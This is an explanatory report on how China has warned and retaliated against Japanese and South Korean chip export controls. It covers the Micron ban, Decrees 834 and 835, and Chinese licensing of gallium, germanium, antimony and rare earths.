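# China's Warnings and Retaliation over Japanese and South Korean Chip Export Controls

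## What Japan and South Korea restrict, and how China can respond

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips, and it has pressed its allies to do the same. Japan is a leading supplier of chipmaking equipment, the machines that manufacture and test chips. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, along with the American firm Micron, are the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors. China buys from both countries and sells them minerals that their factories need. It has responded to the American campaign with warnings, a purchasing ban on Micron and controls on minerals. It aimed many of these measures at the United States, or at Japan over Taiwan, rather than at any Japanese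 or South Korean chip rule.

### The American and Japanese controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment for making advanced chips. It also limited what American citizens and firms may do to support advanced chip production there. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restates that it imposed the controls because such chips could help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance.

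Factories outside the United States make many of these goods, so the bureau relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. For example, if a South Korean factory makes a chip on machines from California, the seller may need a US licence to ship it to China, even if the chip never enters the United States. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, describe a power over anything that uses "even the smallest amount of American technology". The bureau's own account is narrower, with several such rules that each cover a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses.

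Even with controls of this kind, Washington still depends on other countries. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies make AI export controls work* notes that no single country makes everything that advanced AI computing requires, and that US allies make much of the memory and machinery.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published an amendment on 23 May 2023 that requires an export licence for 23 types of high-performance chipmaking equipment. It took effect on 23 July. METI's outline of the amendment, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), sorts the equipment by production step. Eleven types deposit thin films on the wafer, four print the circuit pattern (lithography), three clean, three etch, one heat-treats and one inspects. The software that runs the machines and the technology needed to design or build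 them also require a licence. METI said the amendment was meant to prevent military use and took into account other countries' controls on chipmaking equipment.

The amendment does not name China, and CSIS, a Washington think tank that translated the documents, stresses that the controls apply whatever the destination. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* explains that exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China is not among them, so the effect of the controls is still uneven.

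Japan's rules are also looser than the American ones. Once a machine has left Japan under licence for a second country, Japanese law does not regulate its re-export to a third. METI can ask the exporter to report such a move, but CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* found that METI cannot enforce a promise to do so. Repairs were another gap, and in 2024 Washington was still trying to stop Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, from servicing restricted machines already in China, work that American firms may not do.

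The United States next expanded its controls substantially on 2 December 2024, adding 24 types of equipment, three software tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new rule covers HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM product then on the market. On the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not ship to without a licence. Most were Chinese, though the bureau listed some of them under addresses in Japan and South Korea.

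The December rule also created two new foreign direct product rules for equipment, one for shipments to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and one for those to named chip plants. Both cover machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology. Almost all modern machines do, so the rules could reach nearly all foreign equipment. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) calls the effect "de facto compliance by other nations".

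The bureau listed 33 countries whose equipment exporters are exempt from the new licence requirements, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. The exemption does not cover HBM, so Samsung and SK Hynix need an American licence to sell it to China wherever they make it. Asia Business Daily reported that South Korean firms told their government the final text had at least reduced the uncertainty and incorporated part of their position.

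### What South Korea itself restricts

South Korea has no published controls on chip sales to China that match the American ones, but its licensing system already covers some AI chips and some chipmaking equipment.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which are munitions and dual-use items (goods, materials or technologies with both civilian and military uses). A catch-all provision covers unlisted goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) lists the penalties as criminal prosecution and a ban of up to three years on exporting strategic items. Enforcement has grown stricter. The customs service found illicit exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won in the first five months of 2026.

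Among chips, South Korea's list covers AI processors that have a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000, a measure that combines operations per second with the length of the numbers processed, and that can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. On 13 July 2026 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources proposed dropping the data-speed requirement. The United States had made a similar change in October 2023, with a lower performance threshold of 4,800. The South Korean proposal also adds equipment, including tools for atomic layer deposition, more types of lithography machine, and the protective films used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The ministry planned to bring the changes into force on 1 September 2026, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026).

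This does tighten controls, and an AI processor sold from South Korea to China may well need Seoul's permission. But the ministry presents the change as alignment with international export control regimes, as it did when it added 21 items, including quantum computers, in February 2025. The measures that single out destinations target countries other than China. The catch-all licensing of 1,402 items concerns exports to Russia, and the ministry's revised form for catch-all goods offers a choice of five countries: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. BKL does not mention HBM among the main changes it describes, and a test of processing performance does not cover memory chips, the main product of Samsung's chip business and SK Hynix.

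Chinese pressure therefore has a different purpose in each country. China wants Japan to withdraw its controls, or at least not extend them. In South Korea, it is mostly trying to prevent controls and to limit how far firms go along with American ones. The United States pushes both countries towards controls, partly by rewarding governments that copy its rules. A US measure of September 2024 on quantum computing and next-generation chips waived licences for countries with equivalent controls. Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls* noted that South Korea was not among them.

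### Why both countries are exposed

Minerals are China's oldest source of leverage. In 2010 China suspended exports of rare earths to Japan after a clash in disputed waters of the East China Sea. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of them. Japan has since looked for other suppliers with mixed success. At the end of 2024 China also accounted for 48% of the world's antimony production, 77% of natural graphite, more than 95% of synthetic graphite and nearly all graphite refining, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. These shares show how limited supply is elsewhere, but they are only a rough guide to what one Japanese or South Korean factory would lose if China cut off exports, since stocks and substitutes differ.

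Chinese retaliation could hurt industries other than chipmaking equipment. Leonard and colleagues reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared China would respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals needed for car production. Toyota was influential and had also invested in a chip plant in Kumamoto. A Japanese government considering a new control must therefore weigh the possible harm to carmakers as well as Tokyo Electron's lost sales.

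Those sales are large. Tokyo Electron's revenue in China rose steeply after 2022, as Chinese chipmakers stockpiled the less advanced machines that the rules still allowed. South Korea earns about two-fifths of its export income from chips. Its chip exports exceeded $40 billion in July 2026, for the second month running, out of total exports of $98.9 billion, according to trade ministry figures reported in *애플 몽니에도 끄떡없는 K반도체… 7월 수출 989억불 '훨훨'* (안, 2026). China and Hong Kong have long been the main market for these chips, although the AI boom has raised demand elsewhere and probably reduced that dependence.

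South Korea also has chip plants in China that it cannot withdraw quickly. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. These plants run partly on American machines, which a US waiver let both firms import freely until the end of 2025. Washington then replaced the waiver with annual licences, and The Korea Times (2025), citing one unnamed person, reported that Samsung had received one for 2026. In November 2026 SK Hynix wanted to install more American equipment at Dalian, partly to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York, but the Commerce Department was reluctant, according to a Reuters report cited by Lee (2026) in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. The plants are also subject to Chinese law, so both the US and Chinese governments can hurt them. When South Korea's trade ministry opened a regular security dialogue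 with chip and AI firms in April 2026, it briefed them on pending US chip legislation and China's new supply-chain decrees, according to 안 (2026) in *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*.

### China's legal instruments

China adopted most of its legal tools for trade retaliation after 2019, when the United States began cutting off the telecoms firm Huawei. The main one is the Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020. It lets the government list controlled goods, require a licence for each export, impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted goods, and ban exports of controlled goods to a particular country or buyer. Article 48 allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that "abuses" export controls and harms China's security or interests.

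Detailed regulations on dual-use items and a single list of the controlled items took effect on 1 December 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues the licences. An exporter must tell MOFCOM who the final user is and what the goods are for, and MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide. ETNews' *[테크 차이나] 중국 부품에 왜 최종사용자를 묻나…수출통제가 바꾸는 구매 순서* (2026) describes a customer who has agreed a price and paid a deposit before the supplier asks for an end-user certificate and a detailed statement of use, which it needs before it can ship. China can use this system to apply pressure without announcing a ban, because MOFCOM can ask further questions or let an application wait, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is political or bureaucratic.

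Like the American rule, the regulations also apply outside China. MOFCOM can require foreign firms to follow its controls when they pass on certain Chinese goods, or products that contain them, to a destination it names. A third-country clause applies this power by making firms anywhere liable if they pass controlled Chinese goods to a banned destination.

MOFCOM can also act against individual organisations. Its export control list names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with dual-use items. Grounds for listing include breaking an end-use promise and endangering China's national security. A milder watch list is for buyers whose end use MOFCOM could not verify. Exporters may still apply to supply these buyers, but they must file a risk assessment with each application and cannot use the simplified licences, and the 45-day limit no longer applies.

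Both lists cut a foreign firm off from Chinese goods. The unreliable entity list, which MOFCOM created in September 2020, can cut it off from the Chinese market. It covers foreign firms that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that break off normal dealings with Chinese companies and cause them serious damage. MOFCOM can bar a listed firm from trading with China or investing there, refuse its staff entry, and fine it. A Japanese or South Korean supplier that stops deliveries to obey Washington could meet the second criterion and face these penalties.

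A separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs cybersecurity reviews. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms networks and banks, must request a review before they buy network products that could affect national security, and the authorities can also open one themselves. The criteria include the risk that politics or trade disputes will interrupt supply, so a foreign government's export controls can affect whether its companies' products pass. If a product fails, those operators must stop buying it. China used such a review against Micron in 2023.

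### From private warnings to measures

News reports often call all of this "retaliation", but the evidence and the target vary widely. Private warnings reach the public only through the press. Leonard and colleagues, citing anonymous sources, wrote in September 2024 that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. In a statement quoted in the same article, the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to politicising trade and to luring countries into a technology blockade, but made no such threat.

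A government's public warning is official, but it can be vague. After Japan announced further chip-related controls in 2025, a MOFCOM official said that China would "take necessary measures" but named neither a product nor a date. The state-run Global Times published the remarks, and WorldECR's *China warns it will counter Japanese export controls* (2025) relayed them.

China's measures are published acts, and the first step in assessing one is to establish which country it targets. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Japan and South Korea were not the target, but a third-country clause in the announcement also barred their firms from reselling the Chinese metals to American customers. Controls that cover every destination can hurt the two countries more directly,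 whatever dispute prompted them.

When China aims export controls at Japan, it names the country. On 6 January 2026 it tightened its controls on all dual-use exports to Japan, which 류 (2026) discusses in *2026년 중국의 대일본 이중용도 품목 수출통제 조치의 함의와 시사점*. MOFCOM later put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list, according to the Center for Economic Security and Foreign Affairs' *경제안보 Review* (2026). The reason China gave in January was Japan's position on Taiwan, not its controls on chipmaking equipment, so the choice of target does not by itself establish that China was retaliating for those controls.

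## The Micron ban and pressure on South Korean memory makers

On the evening of 31 March 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a cybersecurity review of the products that Micron sells in China. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) translates the one-sentence announcement in full. The announcement cites the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures, and gives as reasons the security of the critical infrastructure supply chain and the danger of hidden product faults. It does not mention any specific product or incident, or any foreign export control.

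### The review and its finding

WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* judged that the CAC had probably opened the review on its own initiative, under Article 16 of the Measures, rather than at an infrastructure operator's request. That would make it the CAC's first such review of a foreign company. DigiChina thought it quite possible that the regulator had acted outside its published grounds for a review, as it had in 2021 with the ride-hailing company Didi.

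Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, pointed to the review's criterion on political interruptions of supply and blamed Washington's frequent changes to its export rules for severely disrupting chip supply. On his reading, Micron could fail the review even if its chips were technically sound, because the US government might order it to stop deliveries. The same reasoning could apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, whose sales to China also depend partly on American rules.

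The CAC announced its finding on 21 May 2023. It said Micron's products had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems that endangered the infrastructure supply chain and national security, and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them, as Bloomberg's *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron's products pose 'significant security risks'* (2023) reported. The regulator did not explain what the problems were or which products had them. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what counts as "critical infrastructure", so a cautious Chinese company might drop Micron even if the order did not cover it. Makers of phones and personal computers could in principle keep buying Micron's products.

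WilmerHale interpreted the review as retaliation for tightening export controls by the United States and its allies, and noted that Japan had announced its own equipment controls at about the same time. METI published the final Japanese rules two days after the CAC's finding. The CAC chose an American company and did not mention Japan, though the timing would fit a signal to Tokyo. Chinese media also accused Micron of lobbying for the American restrictions, according to DigiChina, which did not check the claim. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could replace its memory more easily than most other imported chips.

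### What Micron lost

*Samsung, SK Hynix face collateral damage from Micron chip ban* (Hwang, 2023) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong brought Micron $4.98 billion, or 16.2% of its sales, in its 2022 financial year. Benzinga put the share at 25%, probably because it included sales through distributors. Micron told investors in June 2023 that customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, including sales through distributors, and that roughly half of that share was at risk. Based on its 2022 sales, the revenue at risk would be a little under $4 billion a year.

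The actual loss is harder to measure because Micron's sales would have fallen anyway. The ban came during a glut that had cut the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, by a quarter in the first three months of 2023. But the damage to Micron's server business seems to have lasted. In October 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. It would still sell to carmakers and phone makers there, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad.

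### The American request to Seoul

In late April 2023, before the CAC reached its finding, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill the gap if China banned Micron. President Yoon Suk Yeol was then preparing for a state visit to Washington. Only press reports document the request. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the world market for DRAM, so a ban would do China little harm if the two South Korean firms supplied more.

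Samsung and SK Hynix had strong reasons to avoid offending either China or the United States. In 2022, Samsung earned 31.5 trillion won ($23.9 billion) in China and SK Hynix earned 16.3 trillion won. But their Chinese plants needed American equipment, which they could import only under a one-year US reprieve due to expire that October. Hwang reported that both firms had halted new investment in China while they waited for Washington's decision.

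Seoul made no public promise to either side. The day after the ban, a vice trade minister, Jang Young-jin, said that the companies would judge for themselves. On 26 May the South Korean trade minister, Ahn Duk-geun, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, in Detroit. MOFCOM said that the two sides had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation on chip supply chains. South Korea did not mention chips in its statement, and said that Ahn had asked for a stable supply of raw materials and predictable conditions for South Korean firms in China. Neither account is good evidence that South Korea made a commitment on Micron, because Beijing had reason to present Seoul as a partner and Seoul had reason to avoid alarming Washington.

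### Who gained market share

Some observers expected the South Korean firms to profit from the ban. Hwang quoted an industry official who predicted that Chinese infrastructure operators would instead turn to the DRAM maker CXMT and to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off.

Recent NAND figures support the official's forecast. The table shows estimates by the research firm Omdia, reported by 정 (2026) in *美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권*. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the three named firms.

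| Share of China's NAND market | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |
| All others | 16% | 11% |

YMTC's share rose by 10.5 percentage points, about half of that from the two South Korean firms, even though the United States had put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

These figures cannot show how much the Micron ban contributed, because they begin two years after it, compare a full year with a single quarter, and leave out DRAM, Micron's main business. Samsung and SK Hynix may well have won some of Micron's server customers in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 Chinese suppliers were displacing them in NAND. Losing market share in China would leave the two companies less exposed to one of Beijing's means of pressure, the threat to stop buying.

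American policy probably contributed to the decline. Under the annual licences for South Korean plants in China, Washington intends to restrict tools that would expand output or upgrade the process, according to 정. The restrictions matter for NAND memory because manufacturers cut costs by stacking more layers of memory cells, which requires new machines. Chinese state media have exploited resentment of the restrictions. After the news about SK Hynix's Dalian plant in November 2026, the Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, according to Lee.

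### The rare-earth letters of April 2025

The next reported pressure on South Korean companies arose from a tariff dispute. In early April 2025, China responded to new US tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths. On 22 April, KED Global's *China bans export of Korean goods containing its rare earth metals* (2025) reported that the Chinese government had sent letters to at least two South Korean power transformer makers. The government told them to stop selling equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors, and warned of unspecified sanctions. A South Korean official said that makers of batteries, displays, electric vehicles, aircraft parts and medical devices had received the same letter.

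The headline overstates the evidence for the letters. The newspaper first named China's commerce ministry as the sender, then corrected this to "the Chinese government". South Korea's industry ministry said it was checking but had not confirmed that any company had received an official letter, and China's commerce ministry did not answer questions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China asks S. Korea not to ship products using rare earths*. Even if the account is accurate, the demand concerned one class of American customers, not all exports to the United States. The report did not list memory makers among the recipients, but the method would still matter to them because it uses a Chinese input to control what a South Korean factory may sell to a third country.

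On 14 October 2025, China publicly barred dealings with five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for assisting an American investigation of Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with Washington. According to 정, the truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

### Decrees 834 and 835

In April 2026 China gave itself broader powers against companies that follow foreign restrictions. Its cabinet, the State Council, published Decree 834 on supply-chain security on 7 April and Decree 835 on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" on 13 April. Both took effect immediately. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the decrees contain few new legal concepts. They combine and extend tools that China had built since 2020, including the unreliable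 entity list.

Decree 834 addresses harm to China's supply chains. Article 14 covers foreign governments that impose discriminatory restrictions, and Article 15 covers foreign companies. The authorities may investigate a company that violates normal market principles, breaks off normal dealings with Chinese partners or discriminates against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to supply-chain security. They can then restrict its trade and investment, bar Chinese organisations from working with it, and refuse entry to its staff. They can extend the penalties to companies it controls, and Article 16 obliges everyone in China to comply, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026).

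In February 2025 MOFCOM put the American clothing group PVH on the unreliable entity list for violating market principles and interrupting dealings with Chinese companies, in a dispute over goods from Xinjiang. Article 15 uses similar wording. Yu, Jiang and Jia (2026), in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, cite the case and say that Article 15 could apply to a firm that stops supplying a Chinese partner in order to comply with foreign law.

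Decree 835 lets China's justice authorities declare a foreign measure improper after considering whether it violates international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the country that regulates it, and whether it harms Chinese interests. Article 6 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out such a measure or help to do so. Chinese organisations can apply for an exception, according to the text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026).

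China can put foreign companies that promote or take part in an improper measure on a "malicious entity list". Penalties include freezing their assets in China, expelling their staff and banning data transfers or business with them, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (2026). Chinese companies that suffer losses can also sue. The European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to The Star's *How China is reinforcing its 'legal shield' against foreign pressure* (2026).

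China first used Decree 835 against two EU subsidy investigations. The Ministry of Justice ordered companies and individuals not to cooperate with the investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, in May 2026, and with that of the online retailer JD.com in August. China has shown that it will use the decree, but neither case involved chips or a memory maker obeying an American export control.

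### What obeying a new HBM control would risk

Suppose Washington extended its HBM rule to a slower type of stacked memory, which SK Hynix makes in South Korea and sells to a Chinese designer of AI processors. SK Hynix would have to stop deliveries or obtain an American licence. If it stopped, the customer could complain to the Chinese authorities, who could open an Article 15 investigation. SK Hynix would argue that obeying a legal prohibition does not violate normal market principles. It is unclear from the decree whether that defence would succeed, but the Chinese side could plausibly argue that the loss of memory threatened an important supply chain.

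The penalties could then reach SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi, because they can extend to subsidiaries. If the authorities restricted the plant's imports and exports, it could not bring in machines and materials or ship memory to customers abroad. According to 정, Wuxi makes 30–40% of SK Hynix's DRAM. Samsung is similarly exposed, since its Xi'an plant makes about 40% of its NAND.

Decree 835 would add a second danger for SK Hynix if the Ministry of Justice declared the American rule improper. The rule would be a natural candidate, since it regulates a sale from South Korea to China because the product contains American technology. After such a declaration, SK Hynix could face a freeze on its Chinese assets and a lawsuit from its former customer. Its Wuxi subsidiary, which is registered in China, could probably apply for an exception, but the decree provides none for the South Korean parent.

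A supplier that follows American rules has to ask who will use the memory and for what, but those checks could expose it to penalties in China, where Article 13 of Decree 834 penalises unlawful collection of supply-chain information. Nye (2026) argues in *When Compliance Becomes the Offense* that Articles 13 and 15 together create an enforcement trap for multinational firms.

Defying Washington would be dangerous too, because SK Hynix could face American penalties and lose the annual licences that let it ship equipment to its Wuxi plant. China also has reasons to hold back, since closing the plant would deprive its own electronics makers of DRAM and make other foreign investors nervous. A fine, a slow investigation or a restriction on new investment therefore seems more likely than the harshest penalties, and might be enough to make a company interpret an American rule as narrowly as it can.

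If Seoul imposed the control itself, Decree 835 would fit poorly, because a South Korean rule on exports from South Korean territory is hard to call extraterritorial. Decree 834 would still apply, and Article 14 would let China respond to the South Korean government as well as the company.

### The American warning and China's answer

On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, Department of Homeland Security and Trade Representative warned American businesses about these two decrees and four later ones. Their advisory said the measures together marked "a significant deterioration in China's investment climate" (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). Two of the later decrees also matter to chipmakers. In a national emergency, Decree 842 lets the state license a protected foreign chip design without its owner's consent. Decree 837 restricts transfers of technology and technical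 staff out of China, which could make it harder to move production from Wuxi or Xi'an. 정 reported that Washington also planned to share the advisory with other governments.

The warning came two weeks before a G20 summit in Miami, where the American and Chinese leaders were expected to discuss extending their truce. 정 interpreted the warning as an attempt to gain bargaining power. The State Department denied that it was connected to the summit.

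The next day, MOFCOM's spokesperson called the advisory a smear and the decrees defensive in *商务部新闻发言人就美国发布中国商业风险提示答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said the decrees targeted no particular country, drew on other countries' laws, and gave law-abiding companies no cause for worry. The spokesperson said the real source of risk was American sanctions and export controls, including new rules on advanced chips. When the first two decrees appeared in April, a state-media commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益* (2026), had explained them more specifically as a response to US threats to sanction Chinese banks over their dealings with Iran.

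The two governments also disagree about whether a company may reduce its dependence on China. The American advisory says diversifying suppliers could bring penalties under Decree 834, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) points out that Article 4 encourages companies to diversify. The American reading goes beyond the text, but it has some support from lawyers who advise companies on Chinese law. Yu and colleagues think Chinese authorities might treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as interrupting normal transactions if they judged the move discriminatory or harmful to China's supply chains.

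## Mineral export controls from gallium to rare earths

China can use Decrees 834 and 835 against a company that has cut off a Chinese customer. Export licences for minerals also let it put pressure on factories that have not cut off any customer, because MOFCOM decides which mineral shipments leave the country. Between July 2023 and October 2025, MOFCOM extended licensing from two minor metals to most of the rare earths and drew up rules for goods made abroad. None of these measures named Japan or South Korea as its target, but most applied to buyers there.

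### Gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that from 1 August exporters would need a licence to ship gallium or germanium to any country. Both metals are used in chips, communications equipment and weapons. The IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control* gives national security and interests as the official reason. The law firm Winston & Strawn judged in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that China was responding to chip controls by the United States and its allies.

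Japan fits that description. METI had published its equipment rules six weeks earlier. Of all the mineral controls up to 2025, this one is the most likely to have been a response to a Japanese chip rule, though the timing matches only loosely and American controls were the larger grievance.

China supplied 94% of the world's gallium and 83% of its germanium, according to Bloomberg figures in The Asia Business Daily's *China's Gallium Exports Recovered in December Last Year... Germanium 'Not Yet'*. Buyers rushed to stock up, and gallium exports reached 7.58 tonnes in July, nearly five times the June figure. Global Times reported that exports of both metals then fell to zero in August. Gallium exports recovered slowly, from almost nothing in September to 0.25 tonnes in October and 1.53 in November. They reached 7.3 tonnes in December, close to the 2022 monthly average of 7.9, according to the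 South China Morning Post's *China's gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*.

Germanium exports did not recover in the same way. China exported an average of 2,216 kg of the metal a month from January to May 2024, 54.9% less than a year earlier. The Rotterdam price rose from $1,350–1,400 per kg before the announcement to $2,100–2,200 in July 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China's germanium, gallium, graphite export controls*. Most of that increase came well after the announcement, as the shortage built up.

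South Korea imported about 5,000 kg of gallium in 2023, up from 4,700 kg in 2022, according to Statista's *Import volume of gallium metal into South Korea from 2019 to 2023* (2024). The annual total includes every supplier and the months before the controls, so it could hide a disruption in the autumn, but it rules out a lasting cut-off that year.

Graphite, the main material in battery anodes, came next. In October 2023 the United States widened its chip controls, and China restricted exports of high-purity graphite the same month, again citing national security. In mid-December MOFCOM said it had approved some graphite licences but gave no details, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why China-South Korea trade drop-off may persist*.

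China announced controls on antimony, a metal used in munitions, in August 2024 and applied them from September. They did not follow an obvious American chip measure, and they had the harshest effect of the mineral controls. CSIS reported that by December, China's antimony shipments had dropped by 97% and prices had tripled.

South Korea has since found other suppliers of gallium and germanium. It remains exposed in graphite, indium and tungsten, according to Son's *How China's Export Controls Accelerated South Korea's Mineral Diversification*.

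### How a buyer gets a licence

Under the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), only the Chinese exporter can apply for a licence to sell to a Japanese or South Korean buyer. The exporter submits the contract, a technical description of the goods and end-use details supplied by the buyer. MOFCOM may also ask for a certificate in which the Japanese or South Korean government vouches for the buyer. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without MOFCOM's permission.

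An ordinary licence covers a single export to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general licence allows repeated shipments for up to three years, but only to exporters with an internal compliance system and fairly stable customers. If the end user or the use changes, the exporter must stop exporting and apply again.

An application can take longer than the limit of 45 working days, about nine weeks. The limit runs from the day MOFCOM accepts the application, which may be later than the day the exporter files it. Time spent on expert opinions or on inspecting the end user does not count toward it. If the case needs approval from the State Council, no limit applies.

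Even a delay within the limit can stop a factory. For example, if a Japanese motor maker holds six weeks' stock of magnets and MOFCOM takes nine weeks to approve the export licence, the production line stops for three weeks.

Deliberate delay is hard to prove from the gallium figures. If MOFCOM observed the same limit in 2023, an application filed on 1 August could have waited until early October, so a slow but ordinary review could explain two months without exports. China Daily reported that MOFCOM had already granted some licences by September. The tiny export volumes in October and November are harder to explain by procedure, although some exporters may have applied late.

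### The December 2024 ban and its third-country clause

The ban of 3 December 2024 was China's first mineral restriction aimed at the United States alone. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. It also bars, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as the synthetic diamond in cutting tools) to the United States, and orders stricter checks on graphite. MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation.

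CSIS considered the ban largely symbolic, because China had shipped no gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the previous year. The third-country clause was more novel, because it also applies to foreign firms that transfer Chinese-made items to an American organisation or individual.

Japan and South Korea buy low-purity gallium from China and refine it to high purity, according to S&P Global. A Japanese refiner with an American customer would have to trace which of its gallium came from China, keep it separate, and find out whether the customer serves the US military. It is unclear whether an American-owned plant in Japan counts as an American organisation, because MOFCOM did not define the term. MOFCOM also did not specify whether gallium refined by a Japanese firm is still "originally produced" in China. The underlying regulation treats Chinese goods and foreign goods made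 from them as separate categories, and the December notice mentions only Chinese goods, which would help the refiner argue that its gallium is not covered.

The notice sets no penalty of its own. MOFCOM's most practical sanction would be to put the refiner on the export control list. A refiner that depends on Chinese metal would probably turn down an American order that might fall under the definition rather than find out whether it does.

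### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

On 4 February 2025 China began to require export licences for certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products. *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) extended the requirement to the rare earths samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and took effect on its release on 4 April. Exporters need a licence for the metals, alloys, oxides and compounds, for magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium, and for sputtering targets, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The requirement applies to every destination. MOFCOM again cited security and non-proliferation, but the immediate trigger was a round of American tariffs, not a chip control.

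MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*. The exemption favours manufacturers in China, because a Japanese company needs a licence to buy loose magnets but may not need one to buy a finished electronic component from a Chinese factory.

China supplied 80% of Japan's rare-earth imports and a third of its rare-earth magnets, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. On 26 May Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car at a plant in Shizuoka. The company gave no reason, but unnamed sources told Kyodo that the controls had delayed parts containing rare earths (Japan Today, 2025). Suzuki planned to restart partly on 13 June and fully on 16 June. MOFCOM had 45 working days to decide an application.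 Allowing for China's public holidays, even an application filed on 4 April, the first day of the controls, would not have required a decision until the second week of June, after the plant had stopped.

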